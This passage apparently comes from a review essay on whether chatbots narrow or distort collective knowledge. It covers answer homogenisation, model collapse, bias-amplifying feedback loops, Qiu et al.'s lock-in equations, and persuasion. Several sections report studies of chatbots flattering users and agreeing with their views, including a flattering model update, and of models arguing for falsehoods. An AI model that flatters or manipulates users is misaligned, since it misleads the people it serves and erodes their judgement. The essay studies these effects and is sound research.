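The evidence for fragmentation is mostly indirect. Experiments on conversational search and sycophancy suggest that chatbots can reinforce what each user already thinks, which could push groups apart. But personalization added little to persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments. None of these studies tested whether people on opposite sides ended up with different facts.

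The two predictions could hold for different subjects. People who ask how a mortgage works rarely reveal their political allegiance, so they will probably all get much the same explanation. Questions about immigration often reveal the user's opinion, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users can then agree with that opinion.

Both could also be true of a single subject. If every supporter of the bus line received the same four arguments for it and every opponent received the same four against it, the town would hear two sets of repeated arguments instead of a debate. Researchers could test for this by asking a chatbot the same questions from accounts with different political histories, then counting how many claims the answers share within each camp and between camps.

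### When agreement is good news

Sometimes people agree because they have found the right answer. The Berlin Wall fell on one date, and a model that stopped inventing facts would score lower on Wright's measure while becoming more useful. Wright and colleagues accept that variety has to be considered together with accuracy and relevance. Their comparison with Wikipedia partly avoids the problem because it counts only claims that also appear in an encyclopedia. The models' poor coverage of local-language articles is therefore more clearly a flaw than a low overall score.

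Many models compare time to a river, and two of them wrote the same motto. Those requests have no correct answer, so accuracy can't explain the similarity. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of truth, because they learn from much of the same text.

Even in science, some overlap between researchers' work is useful. Hao and colleagues point out that it may help with replication and produce solid solutions to particular problems. The danger, as in Zollman's models, is that a field settles on one approach too early.

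### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest remedies change how people use a finished model. Jiang's team tried min-p sampling, which lets a model choose unlikely words more freely when no single word is much more likely than the rest. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because they reanalysed the human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no gain in variety over ordinary methods.

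Schaeffer's team had more success rewording the request. They tried five new versions on 15 models and 12 subjects. One told the model it was a poet known for startling images, and another asked it to work out what most models would write and do something else. All five increased the measured variety of the answers, and the poet version more than tripled it on one measure. With the most effective versions, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers the labelling model couldn't classify.

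It is less clear that the models produced more ideas. The number of ideas, calculated with Wright's formula, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. The share of unclassifiable answers also rose, from 20% to around 40%, so some of the new variety may have come from obscure answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the metaphors were good. They tested only metaphors, so the results don't show whether rewording a factual question would bring out facts that a model usually omits.

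Users won't ask for something different unless they suspect that an answer is narrow. A company could avoid this problem by adding that request itself, where users don't see it.

For factual questions, the best-supported remedy is to have the model read web pages before it answers. In Wright's study, this raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600, which is still only half the score for search. The gain was greater for countries whose search results were more varied, and the United States was among those that gained most. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text fills the pages that models read. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that AI already produces about half of all article-style web pages. The share may differ among pages that search engines rank highly.

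Developers could also change how they train models. Preference training probably causes some of the sameness, and a 2025 study by Murthy, Ullman and Hu, which Wright's team cites, found that alignment reduces the variety of concepts in models' answers. Jiang's team had 25 people judge each answer in a large set, and found that the models developers use to predict human ratings did worse where people's tastes differed. Training that rewards answers the average reader would like may discourage answers that some readers would love and others would hate. Jiang's team therefore wants developers to preserve variety during training but, as Schaeffer's team points out, has not shown that any particular change would do so.

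All these tests measured what models write rather than what people do with it. More varied suggestions will help only if different people choose different ones. Doshi and Hauser let some writers ask for up to five AI ideas instead of one, and those writers' stories were still more alike than the stories people wrote without AI.

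## Can feedback between people and AI entrench false beliefs?

If a later chatbot is trained on the voter's post about the bus line, it may repeat any mistake in the post. A reader who already believes the mistake will then think she has found independent support for it.

Two feedback loops could spread mistakes, and people often confuse them in public discussion. In one, models learn from text that other models wrote, which can make them worse even if nobody's beliefs change. In the other, people learn from a model that has learned from people. This could lead to lock-in, where a belief becomes so entrenched that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

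### Models that learn from models

Model collapse is the degradation of a model trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they distinguish. In early collapse a model loses rare information, and in late collapse its output shrinks to a narrow range that no longer reflects the original data.

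Rare information disappears first because a sample can easily miss it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 statements about the bus line concerns wheelchair access. A model learns from these statements and writes 1,000 new ones, which become the only training data for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions wheelchairs is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, the successor can't learn about wheelchair access or pass the information on. Fares and timetables are mentioned so often that they will almost certainly remain in the data.

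In this example each model's output replaces all earlier data, and that assumption does most of the damage. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, errors grew with every generation, and by the tenth the smallest model was writing sentences such as "It was other." When the researchers added each model's stories to the existing data instead, errors stayed level or fell. A larger quantity of purely synthetic data slowed the decline but did not stop it, so keeping the original stories mattered. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those originals, so even the "real" data in this test came from AI.)

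For a simple linear model, the team could show why. If new data replace old data, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the output of generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is ten times the original in the first case and at most 1.55 times in the second.

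In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. In one test, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the test called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser's team said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic because developers do not delete their old data, but they take the loss of rare data seriously. Schaeffer also co-wrote the Gerstgrasser team's paper, so the two papers are not independent.

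*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It compares models trained on the same total amount of data and finds that a mixture of real and synthetic data generally does worse than real data alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement disappears once the questions are separated:

| Question | Answer when developers keep the original data |
|---|---|
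| Does the error grow without limit? | No, in the tests by Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
| Is the model as good as one trained on the same amount of real data? | Generally not, according to *Strong Model Collapse* |
| Does rare detail survive? | Not always. Gerstgrasser's image models stopped producing details such as glasses |

The August 2026 review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* agrees that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably collapse, and that a high enough proportion of real data keeps models stable. That proportion may be getting harder to maintain. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that AI text became about four times as common among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025. It also notes that thousands of models draw on and add to the same pool of data, whereas most of the theory describes a single chain of models.

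The most likely harm to collective knowing from this loop is that future chatbots will have less information about unusual subjects, even if they remain fluent about common ones. The loop doesn't by itself make anyone more certain of something false.

### How a small bias grows

The second loop involves people's judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested its steps in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sadder.

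The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a model can't find a reliable pattern, it can improve its score by leaning towards the more common answer. If the labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time. A model that the researchers trained on such labels did exactly that, while one trained on accurate labels with the same small bias did not exaggerate it.

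Next, a new group of 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the model's answer for each set and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they called 49.9% of the sets sadder. While working with the model they averaged 56.3%, and by the last of six blocks they had reached 61.4%. These percentages count only the answers people gave before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

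The bias did not grow when people took the model's place in the chain. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. The AI label explained part of this difference. Participants picked up less of the AI's bias when the researchers told them it was a person, but they still picked up some.

In a task about the direction of moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate in their own judgements, while those who worked with a biased one became more biased. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Feedback therefore amplifies a system's errors as well as its accuracy, and people are poor at noticing when it amplifies errors.

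Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man in 32% of trials before seeing some of these images and in 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that simulated biased AI also amplified stereotypes in several groups of English-speaking adults.

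These experiments tested each half of the loop, but no second model learned from the people whom the first had influenced. They also did not test whether the bias lasted. People showed some ability to correct themselves without help, as the first group's "more sad" answers fell from 57% in their first block to 52% in later ones. A real loop would entrench the bias only if it added bias faster than people corrected it.

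### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to work out when that would happen. Suppose that 100 residents want to know how many passengers a day the bus line would carry. In each round, every resident counts the passengers on a similar line once. The counts are noisy but right on average. Each resident also tells a chatbot her current estimate and how confident she is. The chatbot combines everyone's estimates with its own evidence and announces the result.

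The trouble begins when the chatbot repeats a resident's own evidence back to her. If she counts 900 passengers, tells the chatbot, and then hears an estimate of 900, she may treat it as a second opinion and so count her own evidence twice. If she does, she reports her increased confidence in the next round, the chatbot passes it on to everyone, and they count the same evidence again.

How much this matters depends on how much users and the AI trust each other, which the model represents with weights. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party's belief, 1 means trusting it as much as one's own, and anything above 1 means trusting it more. Each user gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, which represents how strongly developers train it on what users think. Qiu and colleagues put these weights in a table called the trust matrix, with zeros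 between users because users in the model never talk to one another.

Confidence is measured as precision, the inverse of the variance. If one count has a precision of 1, the average of 20 independent counts has a precision of 20. With N participants in all (one AI and N − 1 users), confidence changes like this:

user's next confidence = her own counts so far + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's next confidence = its own counts so far + (N − 1) × λ₁ × a user's confidence

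A user's confidence therefore returns to her two rounds later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the echo fades. If it is above 1, each echo is louder than the last, and beliefs lock in. Lock-in therefore requires

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and beliefs converge on the truth. Raising both weights to 0.2 increases the product to 4, and beliefs no longer converge on the truth. Lock-in is therefore possible even if everyone discounts what they hear by four-fifths. The threshold is at weights of 0.1, where the product is 1.

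The equations give the following figures for one resident, if the AI also makes one count per round:

| Rounds | Her own counts | Counts by everyone, including the AI | Her confidence, weights of 0.05 | Her confidence, weights of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 505 | 6 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 13 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,020 | 27 | about 1,050,000 |

Each person makes only one new count per round, but with weights of 0.2, confidence doubles every round on average. After 20 rounds the resident is as sure as if she had made a million counts, more than 500 times as many as anyone has made. Even a surprising new count will then hardly change what she believes.

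The theorem in Qiu's paper appears to contain a slip. As printed, it gives users' private estimates no chance of reaching the truth. But a private estimate is the average of a user's own counts, which always approaches the truth as the counts accumulate. The proof in the appendix instead follows the aggregate belief, which includes what the user has heard from the AI. Above the threshold, the probability that aggregate beliefs converge on the truth is zero.

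### How wrong would they be?

The residents can have zero probability of reaching the truth and still come close to it, because an estimate that is wrong by one passenger also counts as failure. With weights of 0.2, the counts from the first two rounds determine about three-quarters of the residents' belief, however long they continue. If those counts are independent, 100 people's errors largely cancel out. Suppose the true figure is 1,000 passengers and a single count is typically wrong by 200. The residents would then settle on an estimate that is wrong by less than 20 passengers. They would be far too confident, but their estimate would be good enough for planning a bus line.

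The loop is most dangerous when people's early evidence misleads them all in the same direction. If the first two rounds took place in the school holidays, and every count in those rounds was 200 too low, the residents' estimates would stay about 150 too low permanently. A simple average of all the counts would be only 20 too low after 20 rounds, and its error would keep shrinking.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only while trust stays high. If both weights fell from 0.2 to 0.05 after round 20, the inflated confidence would shrink by three-quarters every two rounds. Sixteen rounds later, a resident's own counts would outweigh what remained. An appendix extends the result to trust that varies between users and over time, but only if trust changes slowly and stays above the threshold.

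The threshold also applies to a chatbot that learns from a single user. The condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, which requires at least one side to give the other's belief more weight than its own. A chatbot that flatters its user might do this, producing something like the one-person spirals in Chandra's model. Personalization could therefore create many small echo chambers instead of one large one.

### A hundred simulated people

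To see how such a loop might work in ordinary language, Qiu's team had GPT-4.1-Nano play both 100 people with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and an authority that could see the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views. The topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling was a disaster, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring.

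On all four topics, the range of opinion shrank and the group ended near one extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was near 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs.

The instructions made this outcome more likely. They described the authority to the simulated people as having expertise, required an unambiguous stance and ruled out answering that the issue was complex. The authority also had to pick one of the existing opinions, so it couldn't propose a compromise. The runs introduced no new evidence, so the simulation couldn't show whether the final opinions would have resisted it. Since none of the four questions has an agreed answer, the simulation shows opinions converging but not false beliefs becoming entrenched.

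*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) tested groups of LLMs on questions with right answers. Groups that started mostly right usually reached the truth, while those that started mostly wrong settled confidently on the wrong answer. Larger groups did no better, and a correct minority usually lost. Hiding the models' confidence from one another made no difference. These groups locked in to an answer because models followed the majority, whereas in Qiu's equations the cause is inflated confidence. The two mechanisms need different remedies, since asking a chatbot to express less certainty would not stop models from following the majority.

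Simulating everyone with one model may also exaggerate how easily people come to agree. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) finds that giving LLMs different roles does little to vary a group's beliefs, while mixing models does much more. Real people differ from one another more than 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano do. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), when networks revised stories in an experiment, AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Another experiment gave preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in groups that mix people and AI.

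*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) isolates the effect of retraining, though on writing style rather than beliefs. In its simulation of 100 authors, a shared AI assistant reduced the variety of their language. Variety fell faster and further when the assistant kept learning from what the authors wrote with its help. Making it adapt to each author instead preserved up to three times as much variety.

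### What ChatGPT users talked about

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT, recorded over a year on a website that gave people access to the chatbot. The researchers had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree of related ideas, and focused on the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

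They measured how varied users' concepts were with

D = 1 − ln(E[T/B]) / ln T,

where T is the size of the whole tree, B is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, and E means the average over many such pairs. If every pair is unrelated, they share only the whole tree and D is 1. If every concept is the same, D is 0.

The researchers made two predictions. Variety would fall over time, and the trend would turn downwards when a new version of GPT, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. Their main measure gave these results:

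| Test | Result for moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the year | Variety fell |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations over the year | Variety rose |
| Three changes of version | The trend turned downwards each time |
| Heaviest 1% of users after version changes | Variety fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The rise in variety among GPT-3.5 users counts against the idea that chatbots steadily narrow what people talk about. But when Qiu and colleagues included all concepts instead of only moral, political and religious ones, variety fell for both models. Light users' conversations became more varied the more they used the chatbot, and heavy users' less so. The researchers suggest that new users discover more things to do with a chatbot, and that people who find it dull stop using it, which would distort the comparison.

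The downturns at version changes are the most interesting result, but they depend partly on the measure. At the third change, only two of six measures fell significantly, and one rose slightly. Qiu and colleagues argue that most other influences, such as a gradual shift in who uses ChatGPT, would not suddenly change the trend on the day the website switched models. But a new version can also differ in its abilities, its tone and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could immediately change what people ask about. The test can't separate these effects from the effect of new training data, and the researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

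Variety of concepts is also an indirect measure of belief. A user who spent a month questioning her views on abortion would cover a narrower range of concepts than one who asked a single question about each of ten religions, whatever either came to believe. The data don't show whether anyone's beliefs were true. The analysis is better evidence that people's conversations changed when the model changed than that a false belief became entrenched.

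### Repeated evidence, gossip and the first bus

The users in Qiu's equations never talk to one another. Letting them talk might not help, because each would pass on a belief that already incorporated the AI's, and in the equations any additional trust can only strengthen the loop. But the equations leave out people's ability to ask each other for sources. A resident can ask her neighbour where he got his figure and disregard it if it came from the chatbot. This works only if they discuss their reasons as well as their conclusions, and if he remembers where he got the figure.

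Nobody in the model discounts repeated evidence either. If enough people realised that the chatbot had learned from people like them, they would trust it less and the weights would fall below the threshold. People might not realise this unprompted, since Glickman and Sharot's participants failed to notice how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. A developer could also discount user opinions that its chatbot had shaped, but would first need to identify them.

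The figures of 0.05 and 0.2 are illustrations, and these studies do not measure the weights for real chatbots. The condition looks easy to meet with 100 users and easier with millions, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and an AI might do something similar. If it gave all 100 residents together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require each resident to trust the AI more than herself. The speed of the loop is also uncertain. If developers retrained a chatbot on users' opinions twice a year, 20 rounds would take ten years.

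Qiu and colleagues also omit fact-checking and independent discovery by AI from their model, and they leave open how these would interact with the loop. Independent sources matter most if they replace users' opinions. A chatbot that takes its passenger figures from the bus company's ticket records rather than residents' beliefs has a λ₁ close to zero on that subject, so no loop can form. Records settle fewer moral and political questions, so chatbots are more likely to learn from people's opinions on these subjects.

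In the equations, fact-checking that only adds evidence at a steady rate would make early beliefs more accurate, but it would not prevent lock-in, because above the threshold confidence would still grow faster than the evidence. Fact-checking could do more by changing whom people trust. If the chatbot had told everyone to expect 850 passengers a day and 1,000 came every day after the bus line opened, residents could see that it was wrong and give its next estimate less weight. If the town voted against the line because 850 seemed too few, residents would have no passenger count to check the estimate against.

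## Do these mechanisms make one another worse?

The residents who counted bus passengers got stuck on a wrong figure only if they trusted the chatbot enough and it learned enough from them. Flattery from the chatbot could increase their trust, and training it on their ratings could make it learn more from them. Yang and colleagues argue that persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops probably amplify one another, which would create a compounding risk for society.

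One mechanism could make another more common, as when flattery leads people to rely on a chatbot more. Two mechanisms could also do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. Suppose flattery alone shifts a voter's opinion by 3 points and heavy reliance on AI alone shifts it by 4. If both together shift it by 12 points, rather than the 7 expected from adding them, the effects have compounded.

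To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare people exposed to neither influence, to each one separately and to both. Such experiments seem to be very rare. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* varied both the bias of search results and the flattery in a chatbot's tone, but in Yang's scheme both belong to persuasion. Most of the evidence concerns one link at a time:

| Proposed link | State of the evidence |
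|---|---|
| Flattery increases reliance | Tested directly; small effects, mostly on what people say they would do |
| People who rely on AI check less and so are easier to persuade | Inferred from separate studies |
| Users' ratings make later models more flattering | Inferred from separate studies and one company's experience |
| Persuaded users' writing passes their beliefs to later models | Conjectured |
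| Uniform answers make one error common to everyone | Inferred from separate studies |

### Flattery and reliance

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. People usually prefer to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those given the flattering chatbot than among those given the neutral one. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

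The flattering chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did. People seem to have preferred the flattering one because they felt understood. Flattery may therefore bring people back to a chatbot without making them more gullible.

Friends could correct a chatbot's distortions if people still talked to them. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further. But in the three-week experiment, people with the flattering chatbot enjoyed socializing slightly less than people with the neutral one and spent about as much time on it, so their friends still had the opportunity to correct the distortions.

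These are mostly measures of what people say they would do. So is the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that people trusted a flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more than a disapproving one and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues in which heavier users were more dependent, but which version of the chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference. That trial varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, so we can't learn much from it about flattery.

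In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix faulty machine-learning programs, once with a flattering chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. The students relied on both about equally, and most (71%) noticed no difference between them. But they over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the flattering chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. The flattering chatbot gave worse advice by design, so following it was bound to do more harm. The experiment therefore suggests that flattery makes reliance more harmful, but not that it makes people rely on a chatbot more.

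### From reliance to persuasion

People who use automated advice tend to give it too much weight, check less for themselves and inherit its errors. Researchers call this automation bias, and *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites evidence of it from before and after chatbots arrived. Guingrich and colleagues suggest it might lead to persuasion, because a polished answer can make readers feel they know something they haven't judged, and they may then adopt the opinion that comes with it.

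There seems to be no published experiment that has some people rely on AI for several weeks and then measures how easily it changes their minds, compared with people who have not used it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that daily use of AI rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while confidence in checking answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. The two trends may be unrelated. Lower confidence could also be a good sign, since people who have noticed several mistakes by a chatbot may feel less sure of their checking and do more of it.

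People could also become harder for a chatbot to persuade as they gain experience with it. A programmer who uses one every day sees it fail more often than someone who tries it once for a study. Even if she stops checking its code, she may still argue with it about immigration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rightly says only that AI's influence could grow if people become more attached to it and rely on it more for advice.

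### From persuaded users to the next model

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows that user ratings can make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might mislead them. Together, these findings suggest a cycle in which users rate flattery highly and training on those ratings produces more of it. However, nobody seems to have tested whether ratings from people a model had persuaded changed a later model. Developers also train models on written principles and artificial examples, which could weaken the cycle, though human feedback is still central.

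A cycle of flattery would not necessarily pass on a belief. If the voter gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises her reasons for supporting the bus line, the developer's system may learn that praise pleases people without learning that the bus line is a good idea. The next user may then get praise for opposing it.

Someone persuaded by a model could pass her new belief to a later model through her writing, but one post is a tiny part of a training set that may also contain posts by people who disagree with her. Persuasion would have to move many people in the same direction before their writing changed what a model told others. Qiu's study of ChatGPT users found that what people talked about changed when the model changed, but it could not trace a belief from a model to its users and then to the next model.

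### One error for everyone

If many people accept the same model's answers, they will share its mistakes. In Marcoccia's experiments, people who could consult a chatbot that was almost always wrong did much worse than people without it. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users talk to one of a few models, so a single update could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Marchal and colleagues call the broader danger an epistemic monoculture, in which everyone gathers information, frames problems and weighs evidence in similar ways.

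Uniform answers have an advantage that is easy to miss, because a shared error needs only one person to find it. Suppose that 1,000 residents each receive a wrong answer about the bus line, and that anyone who checks hers finds the mistake and tells everyone:

| Share of residents who check | Same error for all: chance that someone finds it | Different error for each: number found on average |
|---|---|---|
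| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |

The shared error is easier to catch than unrelated mistakes, however many people check, but it does more harm if nobody catches it. A thousand unrelated mistakes will partly cancel out in a vote, while a shared one pushes everyone the same way. If one resident in 100 checks, the town will almost certainly find the shared error, but if only one in 10,000 does, the error will probably go unnoticed and affect the vote. Uniform answers and offloading could therefore be much more dangerous together.

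In reality, a resident who found the error might tell only the chatbot. Asking a second chatbot would not help if that chatbot had learned from the same faulty source. No experiment seems to have varied both how uniform people's answers are and how much people check them.

### Two changes that matter together

The lock-in condition also shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, beliefs lock in when the number of users, times the weight the AI gives each user's belief (λ₁), times the weight each user gives the AI's (λ₂), is greater than 1. The echo of a user's own confidence changes by that factor every two rounds. With 100 users:

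| | λ₁ | λ₂ | Product | Echo after 20 rounds, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| AI learns 80% more from users | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Users trust the AI 80% more | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.62 | About 120 |

Either change alone makes the echo fade more slowly, but both together make it grow. Qiu's team ran 15 simulations at each of several values of the product around the threshold. At 0.9, beliefs moved towards the truth, but at 1.1 they settled on a false value in every run.

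This shows only that compounding is possible. Nobody knows the weights for real chatbots or whether flattery could raise trust by 80%. Cheng's 6% to 9% increase in trust is on a rating scale, and researchers can't convert it into a weight. Even if λ₂ rose by 9%, the product would rise only from 0.5 to 0.545. Each weight would have to rise by about 41% for the product to reach the threshold. But Cheng measured trust after a single session, and months of use could change it more.

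### Forces that pull the other way

Flattery pulls people apart by confirming what each already thinks, while uniform answers pull them together. In Qiu's equations, division can even prevent lock-in. Suppose that supporters and opponents of the bus line use separate chatbots, each of which learns from only 50 people. With both weights at their higher values, the product for each group is

50 × 0.09 × 0.18 = 0.81,

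which is below the threshold. But the weights may not stay the same, since people tend to give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one, and a chatbot might do the same. If both weights rose by another 12%, each camp would lock in to its own belief. A survey that measured only the overall variety of opinion might then find nothing wrong.

Distrust is a more direct brake because it lowers λ₂ in the equations. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) finds that LLMs can change the minds of debate participants and audiences, but that people look at the arguments more critically when they know or suspect that AI is involved. But Chen's chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI, so knowing that AI is involved does not always reduce persuasion.

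People also become suspicious only after they notice that something is wrong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions by ChatGPT users. About 1.3% said that flattery had damaged their trust, while about 10% were positive about flattery or similar behaviour. One user reported that ChatGPT's encouragement had left them deeply convinced that a project would succeed. These figures probably understate distrust, since people who have given up on a chatbot have less reason to discuss it.

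### The cost of distrust

Distrust protects people from bad arguments, but it can also stop them from learning from good ones. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, applies this idea to AI. It claims that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that developers may plausibly fail to make it equally truthful. If so, convincing arguments for false conclusions will be everywhere, and finding an argument convincing will no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion.

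Philosophers call such a loss of grounds "undercutting defeat". It removes a reason for holding a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, a wall that looks red is probably red, but if you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you can no longer tell much about its colour by looking.

The size of the loss depends on how much more often people make convincing arguments for true claims than for false ones. Suppose someone will make a convincing argument for a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A voter who thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true should become 80% sure after hearing such an argument. If AI raises those chances to 95% and 90%, the same argument should make her only 51% sure. A voter who doesn't know that AI has changed the odds will still become 80% sure, which is badly overconfident. If she does know, she loses most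 of what she could have learned from an honest engineer with a good case.

The two claims about future AI have mixed support. AI already persuades people by text better than elite debaters do, but its lead disappeared when researchers limited how much it could write and how fast. A simple instruction made the chatbot in one of Costello's experiments much more accurate, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. AI can be persuasive without being untruthful, but some developers have made models that will argue for falsehoods when asked.

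The argument also applies mainly to readers who can judge a claim only by how convincing the case for it seems. Someone who can check each step of a mathematical proof doesn't need to know who wrote it. Ticket records can support a claim about passengers, and an engineer who has been right for 20 years can point to her record. Distrust therefore does the most harm to newcomers with good arguments that other people can't easily check. The paper also warns that such AI could encourage motivated reasoning, since people could get an impressive argument for whatever they wanted to believe.

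*Sophistry on steroids?* argues that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on in public debate. Distrust offers little protection against this, because the voter can doubt every argument a chatbot gives her and still never think of the running costs if nobody she hears from mentions them.

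### Could the decline become permanent?

Yang and colleagues warn that it may be critical to act before AI erodes society's ability to respond. *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* gives a reason to think that erosion could feed on itself. People with good information and reasoning tools can recognise what would improve them further, while people with poor ones find it harder to tell what is wrong. The pessimistic version of the argument runs as follows:

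1. A community repairs its ways of finding things out only if somebody notices that they are failing.
2. Noticing and repairing a failure takes the same abilities that AI may weaken, such as checking claims and judging independently.
3. Help from elsewhere will not make up for what the community has lost.
4. Past some point, therefore, the decline continues by itself.

In most cases of recovery, somebody had to notice the problem. In 2011, a leading psychology journal published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. The author had used the field's normal methods, so many psychologists began to suspect those methods. In 2015, a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in only 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. Many researchers now register their plans in advance so that they can't adjust the analysis to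 suit the results.

The same case counts against a strong reading of the second premise. The psychologists who exposed the problem had trained in the field that produced it, so the ability to notice a failure can survive years of bad practice. Sometimes a failure is so obvious that noticing it takes little skill. In 2025 the journal *Neurosurgical Review* suspended submissions after a surge of AI-written manuscripts and retracted 129 publications. OpenAI's users did not need to understand preference training to see that GPT-4o was flattering them. It is much harder to notice that an accurate answer is one-sided.

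Soviet genetics is a harder test, because the state deliberately removed people who could correct the error. In 1948 it suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, and dismissed many geneticists. His influence lasted until the mid-1960s. Physicists, whom the state needed for its nuclear programme, sheltered some genetics research in their own institutes and spoke out against Lysenko's allies. Geneticists abroad also continued their work. Soviet biology recovered with help from these people, whom Lysenko did not control, and this contradicts the third premise. However, the recovery came only after serious damage and a long delay.

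*AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* gives cults as an example of bad thinking that sustains itself, since they often make members cut contact with family and friends who might question it. This isolation makes correction harder, but often doesn't prevent it for good. The sociologist Eileen Barker found in the 1980s that most people who joined the Unification Church (the "Moonies") left within a few years.

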